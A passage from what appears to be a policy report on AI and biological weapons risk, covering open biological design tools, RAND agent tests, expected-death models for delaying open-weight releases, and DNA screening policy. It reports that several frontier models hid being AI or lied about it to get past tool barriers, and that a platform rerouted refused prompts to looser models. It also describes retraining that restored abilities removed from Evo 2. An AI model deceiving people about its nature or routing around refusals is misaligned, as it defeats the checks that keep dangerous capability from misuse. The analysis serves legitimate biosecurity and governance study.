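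The point at which rivals catch up with a withheld model would be harder to detect in biology than in cybersecurity. Anthropic and CAISI could test GLM-5.3 against real software and count the exploits within weeks of its release. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, and laboratory trials with harmless tasks take months.

The same delay would also help defenders less in biology than in software. A model that finds a software flaw can often help write the repair, which the vendor can send to millions of machines at almost no cost. Vaccines and protective masks have to be manufactured, and no one can patch a weakness in the human body. The nearest biological equivalent to a patch is an update to the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders, which a closed model might help test. If most of the flaws reported under Glasswing were still open after five months,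 physical defences started when a developer withholds a biological model would mostly be unfinished when an open equivalent appeared.

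## Biological design tools that are already open

Biologists use hundreds of specialised models that predict or design proteins, genes and drugs, and anyone can download many of them for free. A developer that withholds a general-purpose language model has no control over these tools. If the tools already supply the dangerous part of the capability, the months gained by withholding the language model may add little protection.

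### How a DNA model differs from a chatbot

Unlike a chatbot, which produces text, a biological design tool returns a sequence, a structure or a score. Most cannot be used to explain a procedure or work out why an experiment failed. Lee and colleagues point out that many also lack a simple interface, so users have to choose settings, format the data and fix errors themselves.

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research centre in California, works much like a language model but with DNA instead of text. Its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and made it fully open, including the weights, code and training data, according to *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025). *With Evo 2, AI Can Model And Design The Genetic Code* (Cowing, 2026) reports that the data came from more than 100,000 species. The largest version has 40 billion weights,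 which fill about 80 gigabytes at two bytes each, a seventieth of the space Kimi K3.1 Pro needs.

Evo 2 reads a stretch of DNA and estimates how likely each of the four letters is to come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence gives the probability of the whole sequence, which tends to be high when the sequence resembles those that evolution has preserved. To judge a mutation, a researcher can compare the sequence with and without it:

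score = log P(mutated sequence) − log P(original sequence)

A strongly negative score suggests that the mutation damages something the organism needs. Evo 2 can identify disease-causing mutations this way, although nobody labelled them in its training data. It can also generate new DNA by choosing one likely letter after another.

Evo 2's developers feared misuse, so they trained the model without viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. This removed every virus that infects people. When researchers prompted Evo 2 for such viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*.

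### The AI-designed bacteriophages

In 2025 researchers gave Evo 2 and its predecessor some further training and used them to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They made the designs in a laboratory, and some of the viruses infected and killed *E. coli*. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025) says there were 16 new viruses and that several were more infectious than the natural viruses they were based on.

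The experiment shows that experts with an open tool and a laboratory can design a working virus, but it is weaker evidence about viruses that infect people. Bacteriophages are harmless to humans, so the researchers could make many candidates and test which ones worked. Anyone designing a human virus would have no safe equivalent of that test. Evo 2's training data also included a great deal of bacteriophage DNA but no human viruses.

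### How many tools are open, and how many have safeguards

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have tried to identify which tools deserve concern. They found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and scored 57 of the most advanced on potential for misuse, maturity and ease of access. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 as red, meaning high concern, and 15 as amber, meaning they need case-by-case assessment. *Global Risk Index* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that over 60% of the red tools are open source, which means at least eight of the 13.

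Availability counts towards the score, so an open tool is more likely to be rated red. The 60% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether the most capable tools are more open than others, but it does show that several tools with serious potential for misuse are already public.

A newer survey covers 1,196 biological models released since September 2024, including some general-purpose language models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports these shares:

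| Feature | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Weights available to download | 23% |
| Code for running the model available | 58% |
| Training data available | 46% |
| Any documented safeguard, all models | 3.2% |
| Any documented safeguard, frontier language models | 95% |
| Any documented safeguard, all other models | 1.4% |

About 275 of the models therefore have open weights, and only about 17 of the specialised ones have any documented safeguard. The number with open weights understates access, because someone with the training data and code can often recreate a small model without its weights.

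The low rate of safeguards is less alarming than it looks, because many of these tools do tasks such as finding small molecules that bind to a protein, and the British index rated about half of even the most advanced tools as needing no immediate action. Epoch AI's previous survey, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, also found that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards. However, the survey counts safeguards without testing whether they work, and Epoch warns that users can easily remove some of them when the weights are public.

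### How well Evo 2's exclusion holds

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving data out of training still protects a tool once someone has its weights. Their set of tests, BioRiskEval, measures how well a model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations and the severity of the disease a virus causes. They applied it to a smaller version of Evo 2, with 7 billion weights.

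They found that someone with the weights could restore some of the missing ability at very little cost. The altered model could predict the sequences of some excluded viruses about as well as it predicted harmless DNA. The ability was harder to restore across more distantly related viruses. In one test of this, the model improved but still did worse than on harmless DNA, and in another it didn't improve significantly. The unaltered model also held some information about the effects of mutations, though its ordinary output showed almost no sign of it.

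The restored ability was still weak. On the mutation test, where 0 means no relationship with laboratory measurements and 1 means perfect agreement, the model's score rose from 0.034 to 0.164. That approached the score of a comparable model trained without excluding any data, which was also weak at the task. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, put the best results at around 0.2 and call this far too low for reliable malicious use. If the model's predictions and the laboratory measurements both roughly follow a bell curve, a model with a score of 0.2 would rank two random mutations correctly about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

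Excluding data therefore seems to protect open biological tools less well than it protects language models. For language models, the research that Bengio and colleagues cite found this protection fairly resistant to retraining. One likely reason for the difference is that a biological tool needs only a modest amount of the right data, most of which is public. Guerra says in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that governments could create tiers of access, so that only legitimate scientists get the datasets most relevant to misuse. This might work for data that laboratories have yet to produce, but it can do little about sequences that people have already copied.

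### The case that open tools make withholding less useful

Any estimate of marginal risk has to count open biological design tools among the tools an attacker already has. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that they may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need a separate policy. On this view, the worst outcome is a pathogen deadlier or harder to treat than any in nature, and biological design tools contribute more to that than a chatbot does.

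Measures aimed at frontier language models also do little to slow the development of biological design tools. Universities build most of the publicly documented tools. According to Epoch AI, the largest biology-specific training runs use about a hundredth of the computing power of frontier runs. Epoch AI thinks the quality and supply of data limit progress more than computing power does. Limits on chip exports may therefore have little effect on these tools, as Zakaria also argues. If one university held back a tool, dozens of other groups could publish something similar, so the delay formula would give a short delay.

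This is a strong argument about specialists, who could do most of the work without a general model.

### The reply: most people cannot use the tools

Downloading a biological design tool does not help someone who cannot operate it. A general model might make up for that lack of skill by choosing the tool, preparing the data, running the program and explaining the result. Harvard's Belfer Center considers this lowering of barriers the most immediate risk and AI-assisted pathogen design the more serious one in the long term.

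The two arguments disagree about whether the model and the tools are substitutes or complements. Here are some invented chances of completing the design stage of a project:

| | Specialist | Non-specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tools nor model | 2% | 0% |
| Tools only | 10% | 0% |
| Model only | 4% | 1% |
| Tools and model | 11% | 5% |

Without the tools, the model raises a specialist's chances by two percentage points and a non-specialist's by one. Once the tools are open, it raises the specialist's chances by one point and the non-specialist's by five. Open tools therefore halve the benefit of withholding the model from specialists and make the benefit of withholding it from non-specialists five times as large. Because there are far more non-specialists, the second effect could easily be larger overall, if a general model really can operate the tools for them.

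### RAND's test of seven agents

Lee and colleagues tested that condition in a June 2026 study for RAND. They used four closed models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3) and three open-weight ones (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6). Each model ran as an agent that could search the web and, in the practical tests, write and run code.

In the first test, the agents had to pick a suitable tool for a task, either from a list of 53 or with no list. On 32 questions about what tools do, such as which one designs proteins, many models scored about 80% or more. On 29 questions about which tool would suit a riskier project, many scored between about 30% and 70%. Refusals explain part of the drop for closed models. But the open-weight models rarely refused and their scores fell too, so the second set of questions was probably harder.

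In the second test, agents had to operate two tools that the risk index had marked as high priority. EVEscape predicts which mutations would help a virus escape antibodies, and vaccine researchers can use it to anticipate new variants. The agents had to reproduce scores from the EVEscape paper, with the tables containing those scores removed. ESM3 designs proteins, and the agents had to use it to redesign a harmless fluorescent protein and a well-known viral one. Each agent had ten attempts at each version of a task.

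Most agents that attempted the EVEscape task could complete it, though not every time. When they failed, it was often because of one small mistake in an otherwise sensible plan, which a person watching might have corrected. On the harmless ESM3 task, the open-weight models did about as well as the best closed ones. Lee and colleagues caution that the task was too easy to reveal any lead the closed models might have in biological design.

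The models differed more in how often they refused requests. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, or their developers' filters, rejected most requests involving viral proteins, while the open-weight models seldom refused. A closed model therefore gave a would-be attacker less help than an equally capable open-weight one, although Lee and colleagues doubt that refusals would stop a determined user.

These results support the reply, but only for the first steps. The researchers had already installed the tools, so the agents skipped a task that beginners often fail at. The study had no human comparison group, so it cannot show how much an agent improves a person's chances. The researchers also did not check whether any of the designed proteins would work. In their scenario, the user has a life-sciences background and a laboratory but no experience with the tools. Far fewer people fit that description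 than resemble the beginners in Active Site's trial.

An unreliable tool also leaves its user with a lot of laboratory work. If one design in a hundred works, a person must make and test about 300 to have a 95% chance of at least one success. If one in ten works, 29 are enough. For the same reason, Lee and colleagues expect the risk to grow as tools become more accurate. More accurate tools would reduce the laboratory work that still holds back people who have an AI agent to run the software.

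### Can the tools themselves keep agents out?

A biological design tool that could detect and block AI agents would remain usable only by experts, even after capable general models became open. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, published in July, tested this idea and found that such barriers did not work against current agents, largely because several frontier language models hid that they were AI systems or gave false answers about it.

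The developer of a closed model could respond by training it to identify itself and by monitoring how customers use it with biological software. Neither measure would restrain someone with an open-weight model, and if the tool is also open, the user can look for the barrier in the code and delete it. When these barriers fail, prevention depends more on controls on the general model.

Developers of new tools could instead keep them on their own servers and check who requests access. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has proposed a framework for this kind of managed access, with stricter checks for riskier tools. It would not affect tools that are already public, but it could limit which tools an AI agent can use in a few years.

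### More important to withhold, but only above a certain level

Open tools probably make it more important to withhold a general model that can operate them well. The tools supply specialised abilities that a language model lacks, and the main remaining obstacle for someone with some biological training is knowing how to use them. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum expects agents to increasingly coordinate several tools across a whole project, from planning to laboratory automation. Withholding the model still achieves little against specialists and state programmes.

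Withholding weights cannot delay access to abilities that open models already have. The three open-weight models in the RAND study, all released in April 2026, could already choose a tool and carry out basic operations with it. A developer could still delay access, perhaps by the usual four to eight months, to a model that runs several tools in sequence, recognises bad designs and improves them without expert guidance.

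Such a model could also weaken the tools' own protections. It might rebuild a tool whose weights are private, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in SecureBio's tests, or help someone without machine-learning skills restore abilities that a tool's developers tried to exclude.

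## Models of the expected harm that a short delay averts

Suppose a model could coach an inexperienced person through making a biological weapon, and withholding its weights delays open access to that help by four months. Based on published figures, the delay might avert anywhere from a few dozen to tens of thousands of deaths. The range is wide because nobody knows how many people would attempt such an attack or how many a successful one would kill.

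### The formula

The expected number of deaths averted is the product of four quantities:

deaths averted = added yearly probability of a pandemic × average deaths in such a pandemic × delay in years × chance that no rival fills the gap

The added probability is the increase in the annual chance of a deliberate pandemic that results from open access to the capability. If that chance is 0.2% while the capability stays closed and 0.5% once anyone can download it, the added probability is 0.3 percentage points. The 0.2% includes any risk from existing open models and biological design tools, since withholding one more model cannot remove that risk.

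The deaths figure has to be a mean, which can be far above the typical case. If nine pandemics kill one million people each and a tenth kills 91 million, the mean is ten million deaths.

The last factor applies to a planned delay. If a developer intends to withhold a model for four months and then publish it, a rival that publishes sooner removes part of the benefit. In the earlier example of two independent rivals, where the first to publish does so after four months on average, the capability would stay closed for about 2.5 of the four planned months, so the factor would be 0.63. A developer that withholds indefinitely and uses the rivals' expected release date as its delay has already accounted for the rivals, so applying the factor would count them twice.

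The expected harm averted is an average over many possible futures. In nearly all of them there is no deliberate pandemic and the delay saves no lives, but in a very few it saves millions.

### Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths a year

In 2025, soon after Anthropic applied its stricter biological safeguards to Claude Opus 4, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated the harm if developers published the weights of models that substantially help amateurs make biological weapons. He expected around 100,000 more deaths a year than if nobody published such weights and closed models had strong safeguards.

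Greenblatt reasons from COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He thinks open models at this level would raise the annual chance of a pandemic like that by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would cause only 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33 points, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people.

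Greenblatt expects a heavy tail, meaning that rare, enormous events account for much of the expected harm. If nine in ten pandemics killed 30 million people and the tenth killed 700 million, the mean would be 97 million. He also worries that one well-publicised attack could inspire others, as mass shootings seem to. He does not show how these considerations lead to his estimate of 100,000, which he calls quite uncertain, so it is better to treat it as an informed judgement than as a calculation.

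Greenblatt still thinks the benefits of publishing such models probably outweigh this cost, because he expects open weights to reduce the larger risk of an AI takeover.

### Four months at a high figure and a low one

At Greenblatt's rate, a four-month delay averts about 33,000 expected deaths. In a hypothetical low case, open access adds only 0.01 percentage points to the annual chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million. That is 3,000 expected deaths a year, so the same delay averts 1,000.

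| | Deaths a year from open access | Averted in four months, no rival | 50% chance that no rival fills the gap | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's figure | 100,000 | 33,000 | 17,000 | 3,300 |
| Low case | 3,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |

The discounts assume that any rival that releases a comparable model does so immediately. If the rival waited two months, half the benefit would remain. The right discount depends mostly on whether Chinese developers keep publishing their best models.

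Even in the undiscounted high case, if the pandemics are the size of COVID-19, 33,000 expected deaths correspond to a chance of only about one in 900 that one would have occurred during the four months. Because this probability is so small, experience can hardly test Greenblatt's estimate. Open models probably reached the capability level that concerned developers in 2025 by the middle of 2026, and no deliberate pandemic has followed. But if the added risk is 0.33% a year, we should expect no additional pandemic in 99.7% of years.

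### When a delay averts deaths and when it only postpones them

The formula counts the deaths that would have occurred during the delay. The delay may prevent these deaths or only postpone them, depending on when defences arrive. The exposure window is the time between open release and the arrival of an effective defence.

If the defence will arrive on a fixed date, each month of delay removes a month of exposure. In the opening chapter's example, a four-month delay cut the window from 36 months to 32, which removes one ninth of the total risk if the risk is the same every month. If attackers need time to learn and prepare, the risk grows after release, and the delay removes the riskiest months, at the end of the window. If the monthly risk rises steadily from zero, the total risk grows with the square of the window's length, and the same four-month delay removes 21% of it (1 − (32/36)²).

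If a government begins work on the defence only after the weights appear, delaying the release does not reduce exposure. A two-year programme leaves two years of exposure whether the release comes in January or in May. The later release leads to the same expected number of deaths but postpones them by four months, which has some value. If each victim loses 30 years of life, postponing the death by four months recovers about 1% of the loss.

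Most real cases probably fall between these. Suppose a government works on a defence at a quarter of full speed until the weights appear, and at full speed afterwards. A four-month delay then lets it complete an extra month's worth of full-speed work before release, which shortens the exposure by one month. Greenblatt's estimate of deaths averted would fall from 33,000 to about 8,300, and the low case from 1,000 to 250.

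A developer can therefore save more lives with the same delay if it tells defenders what is coming. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, but nobody seems to have prepared for open reasoning models in the months after o1-preview.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports what the institute calls the largest study of expert views on the subject. The institute asked 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The table gives the specialists' median answers.

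| Scenario | Chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The AI safeguards in the last row include keeping frontier models' weights closed and stopping users from getting round refusals. The whole package lowers the risk by 0.85 percentage points. Closed weights alone would presumably lower it less, since screening also contributes. If closed weights accounted for the whole reduction, four months of closure would lower the chance of an epidemic by about 0.28 points. That would avert 280 expected deaths if each epidemic killed 100,000 people, and 85,000 if each killed 30 million. The forecasters gave only a minimum size for the epidemic, so it is unclear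 which figure is closer.

The troubleshooting condition has already been met. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 matched the top team of virologists by April 2025, although most participants had not expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, the specialists' answers would imply a current risk of 1.5% a year.

Active Site's laboratory trial gives a reason not to read these estimates too literally. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 forecasters taken before the trial's results came out. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with language models to complete the core tasks, and the median virologist expected 40%, but only 5.2% did. Specialists had underestimated how fast the models would improve on tests and overestimated how much they would help beginners in a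 laboratory.

The trial's results only slightly changed forecasts of the overall danger. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. These estimates cover laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

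Parry and colleagues also asked how the forecast would change if a later trial showed a greater benefit from language models. If 25% of novices succeeded with a model and 5% without, the median forecast would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would only about double the forecast risk, presumably because an attacker faces other obstacles and some outbreaks would not involve novices. The forecasters did not expect such a gain soon. Their median prediction was that 7% of novices with language models would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial.

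Forecasters' estimates varied widely around the medians. In the first round, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

### Righetti's model of lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, breaks the yearly risk into separate steps. He works at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. He considers only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five who try to start an epidemic without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. His estimate multiplies six numbers:

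- how many people have the money and education to try
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles, such as avoiding the police
- the share who would attempt it in a given year
- the chance that a release causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths
- the average number of deaths in such an epidemic, which he puts at 2.5 million

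He compares the present with a future in which AI passes two tests. In a three-month trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by ten percentage points. It also helps people write attack plans that a panel of security specialists judges satisfactory. In a third scenario, AI also helps people identify viruses that could cause a pandemic.

| | Without such AI | AI coaches laboratory work and planning | AI also helps find dangerous viruses |
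|---|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% | 1.3% |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 | 52,000 |

The estimates assume no new safeguards, so the AI could be an open-weight model or an unprotected closed one. Coaching from the AI adds an estimated 12,000 deaths a year, so a four-month delay would avert 4,000. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own figures. Their median estimates were 2,000 deaths a year without such AI and 8,000 with its coaching, a difference of 6,000 a year, or 2,000 over four months.

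Righetti expects a larger rise in the probability than Greenblatt does, of 0.9 percentage points a year, but arrives at a much lower death toll because he assumes smaller epidemics. His average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic is a twelfth of Greenblatt's figure for COVID-19. Historical data give little help in choosing between the two. Most of the estimates Righetti compares imply an average of between 1 and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but this falls to between 0.4 and 1.1 million if he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

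His central figures are also medians of a simulation, whereas expected harm is a mean. For the coaching scenario, his 90% interval runs from about 1,200 deaths a year to 305,000. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that could be many times higher or lower than the central guess, the mean is about four times the median. The coaching would then add about 50,000 deaths a year, or 17,000 over four months. Much of the gap between Righetti's and Greenblatt's estimates may therefore come from how each counts the worst cases.

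### How many people would try

The number of capable people who would attempt an attack is the weakest input in all these estimates. Righetti assumes that each year about 0.3 per million biologists with a doctorate and laboratory training would spend at least a month trying to make a virus for an attack. He assumes 0.03 per million for science graduates and 0.01 for everyone else. Worldwide, these rates imply that two or three people begin such a project each year. He doubles the two lower rates in the AI scenario, because people may be more willing to try something that looks achievable.

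He reached these rates by comparing several kinds of evidence, which disagree widely. Among the people who tried to obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons over 30 years, about two were science graduates who might have chosen an epidemic agent if they could have made one, a rate of roughly 0.01 per million a year. Attempts to assassinate American presidents give about 0.1 per million. Some forecasters in his survey gave rates as high as 100 per million, but he thinks they misread the question.

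Public records probably miss many attempts. The United States has had about eight publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly 0.3 a year, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Terrorists' interests also come in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s. But COVID-19 does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to al-Qaeda or Islamic State.

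Many who start would also give up. Righetti estimates from records of past plots and other evidence that about a third of those who spend a month on the effort would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. An AI coach would have to produce results quickly to help most of them.

The rate of attempts matters most when attempts are likely to succeed. In Righetti's simulations, total deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only science graduates' laboratory success is raised, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their rate of attempts is raised, to one per million. Raising both brings the total above 100,000. If open models made people both more likely to try and more likely to succeed, estimates that change one input at a time would miss most of the harm.

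Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models is rare direct evidence about who asks AI for help that could contribute to biological weapons. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that, in 30 days of activity, the company found about 35 separate research efforts that might be cause for concern. Anthropic described five cases in detail. All five involved working scientists, and the company said it could not assert that they meant harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

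At that pace Anthropic would find over 400 such efforts a year, though most could be ordinary research on dangerous pathogens. If one in 200 were malicious, there would be two malicious efforts a year on one company's service, nearly as many as Righetti's rates imply for the whole world. The cases also don't represent the people who account for most of the added risk in his model, those without advanced training. An attacker who knows that Anthropic monitors its service may prefer an unmonitored model.

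One case is relevant to how much rivals' models reduce the benefit of a delay. In May 2026, Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more transmissible. According to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, the request came through an intermediary platform that automatically sent prompts Claude refused to other models with looser safeguards. For users of such a platform, one developer's restraint achieves very little if a comparable model will answer.

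### The case for a much lower figure

Sceptics note that biological terrorism has done little harm. Righetti cites a count of nine deaths from such attacks between 1970 and 2019. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, and bombs and guns are easier ways to get it. A contagious disease would also kill their own supporters. No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, and anyone trying to would still need materials, manual skill and months of patience.

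AI developers' tests do not rebut this argument. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that existing evaluations arguably fail to measure the physical bottlenecks that sceptics cite. Active Site's trial came closer to measuring them and found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would drive an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, and placed deliberate use of AI as a weapon in a second tier. Because the 50-death threshold mostly captures more common disasters, the forecast is weak evidence about the risk of a rare pandemic that kills millions.

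A quarter of Parry and colleagues' forecasters put the yearly chance of a large outbreak at 0.005% or less. A sceptical estimate might take 0.005% as the baseline and suppose that open access adds another 0.005 percentage points. At Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per outbreak, a four-month delay would then avert about 40 expected deaths, or 500 if the outbreaks were pandemics the size of COVID-19.

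The sceptics and Greenblatt disagree less than these totals suggest, because he assumes the model gives amateurs substantial help. The sceptical figure is probably closer if the model is no more useful to beginners than those in Active Site's trial. If it can coach novices to success, Righetti's estimate is the best supported, at about 4,000 deaths over four months at the median and perhaps 17,000 when the worst cases are fully counted.

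### What four months of closure costs

The developer also has to count the benefits people lose while the weights stay closed. Greenblatt values each death averted at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the harm from open models at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To outweigh that, open weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than the same model would as a closed service, and he doubts they would. For a four-month delay, the deaths averted are worth $33 billion to $330 billion under his estimate and $1 billion to $10 billion in the low case. Open weights could plausibly bring benefits as large as the low-case figure, given how many firms build on them.

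The discount for rivals applies to these benefits too. If another developer publishes a comparable model next week, users get most of the advantages of open weights anyway, just as attackers get help anyway. A high chance of such a release makes the decision less important, but does not by itself favour publication. The discount does not apply to the sales and influence the developer loses by withholding, because a rival's release may increase those losses.

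Greenblatt thinks publication probably does more good than harm because open weights let researchers outside the companies study a model's internal workings and retrain it freely, and make the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity in expectation, or 1.6 billion of the eight billion people alive. Four months of earlier access would offset 33,000 deaths from pandemics if it lowered that total by one part in 48,000.

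That required reduction is small, but nobody has measured whether open weights achieve it, and Greenblatt concedes that they could also speed up the development of dangerous AI. The required reduction is larger for people who are less worried about AI. The institute's median expert gives a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if it progresses rapidly, and a 2% chance if it progresses slowly. Assuming the catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, earlier access would have to reduce expected deaths by one part in 2,400 if progress is rapid and one part in 480 if it is slow.

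Greenblatt does not advocate publishing such models. He thinks publication would cause many deaths in expectation in exchange for an uncertain reduction in a later risk, and would consider it an aggressive act for a company to make that choice alone. He also thinks that people mainly concerned with AI takeover should not campaign against publication at this level of capability. He expects open release to become harmful overall once models can greatly speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without human help, and probably once they can speed up the development of new biological weapons. If companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models, the case for publishing would weaken sooner.

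He recommends that developers who do publish remove virology data from training, which he guesses might cut the risk by half or two thirds. If filtering halved the risk and a rival published an unfiltered equivalent four months later, filtering would avert about 17,000 deaths, based on his figure. Withholding the weights would avert 33,000, but users would have to wait four months for an open model. OpenAI's lighter filtering of gpt-oss had little apparent effect on its biological ability, so a developer would have to test the filtered model before relying on this reduction.

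## How long biosecurity defences take to build

How much harm a delay averts depends on which defences people can finish before the weights become public. Axios reports that RAND's 2026 strategy against AI-enabled biological attacks has nine measures, including controls on sensitive biological data and tools. RAND also treats public-health preparedness as a deterrent, presumably because an attacker gains less from an outbreak that a country can contain. Some defences take months to build and others take years, while withholding a frontier model probably delays open access by about three to eight months.

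Defences also differ in how useful they are before they are finished. A government that has bought half the respirators it wants can already protect half the people it intends to, but a bill still going through Congress does not yet protect anyone.

### Filters and monitoring on closed services

The developer of a closed model can run a classifier alongside it, a second model that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look like weapons work. Casper and colleagues say the leading closed developers often combine classifiers with safety training and enforcement of their usage rules. Developers can put such defences in place quickly. Anthropic published a research version of its classifiers around the end of January 2025 and was running classifiers on Claude Opus 4 by 22 May, less than four months later.

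A developer can also limit who gets particular abilities. Axios reports that Anthropic does not offer protein design and other research biology abilities to general users of its most capable model. The main obstacle is that biologists ask many of the questions a filter is meant to catch, so a strict filter blocks ordinary research unless the developer checks who its users are and makes exceptions.

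These measures are more a requirement for gaining the delay than a way to use it, because keeping a model's weights private achieves little if the closed service freely answers dangerous questions.

### Safeguards that travel with the weights

Removing hazardous material from a model's training data could protect people even after its weights are published. This need not take much computing power. Casper and colleagues cite a filter that used less than 1% as much as the training run that followed, though it also removed many harmless documents.

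The training schedule sets the lead time for data filtering. Knowledge is hard to remove from a model after training, so a developer has to filter the data for its next model. The developer may discover that the filter failed only at the end of a long run, and then have to train again from scratch. If a run takes six months, one failure extends the project to twelve.

Filtering training data seems to work best when a developer removes a whole scientific field, and less well for niche topics. Researchers do not yet know whether larger models need heavier filtering because they can infer missing facts from harmless ones. A developer could filter the data for its next model within the delay gained by withholding weights, or soon after, but could not be sure that the filtering had worked. Filtering also would not stop a rival from publishing an unfiltered model of the same ability.

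Tamper-resistant training, which tries to make a model's safeguards survive further training by its users, has no completion date. According to Casper and colleagues, enough retraining and data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to increase the amount required.

### DNA synthesis screening

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy synthetic DNA or RNA. Suppliers screen orders by checking the customer and comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms. Screening works the same way whether the customer got advice from an open model, a closed one or a textbook. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* argues that almost every route to engineering a pandemic pathogen relies on synthetic DNA or RNA, and that a few suppliers and countries dominate the production of complex genes. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen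 U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* names screening and AI model safeguards as the two critical points for intervention.

The software already exists and many suppliers use it. Moving from voluntary to enforced use has been the slow part, as the American record shows.

| Date | Step in US policy |
|---|---|
| 2010 | The government issues voluntary guidance |
| April 2024 | A new framework makes screening a condition of federal research funding |
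| 5 May 2025 | President Trump orders agencies to revise or replace the framework within about three months |
| 13 October 2026 | Date the 2024 framework had set for a stricter standard |
| 5 November 2026 | The White House issues the replacement, NSTM-6 |
| October 2027 | NSTM-6 comes fully into force |

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes the path forward after the May 2025 order as uncertain. The *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency, said only that the agency would update visitors once a new framework was available.

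According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the stricter standard planned for October 2026 would have extended screening to sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they do not come from a regulated organism. Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that less than two weeks before that date, suppliers were still waiting for the guidance they needed to apply the standard.

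The replacement policy is stronger than the 2024 framework. Under its terms, anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA inside a laboratory) from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards and try to get dangerous orders past the screeners. A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. Violators can lose their funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

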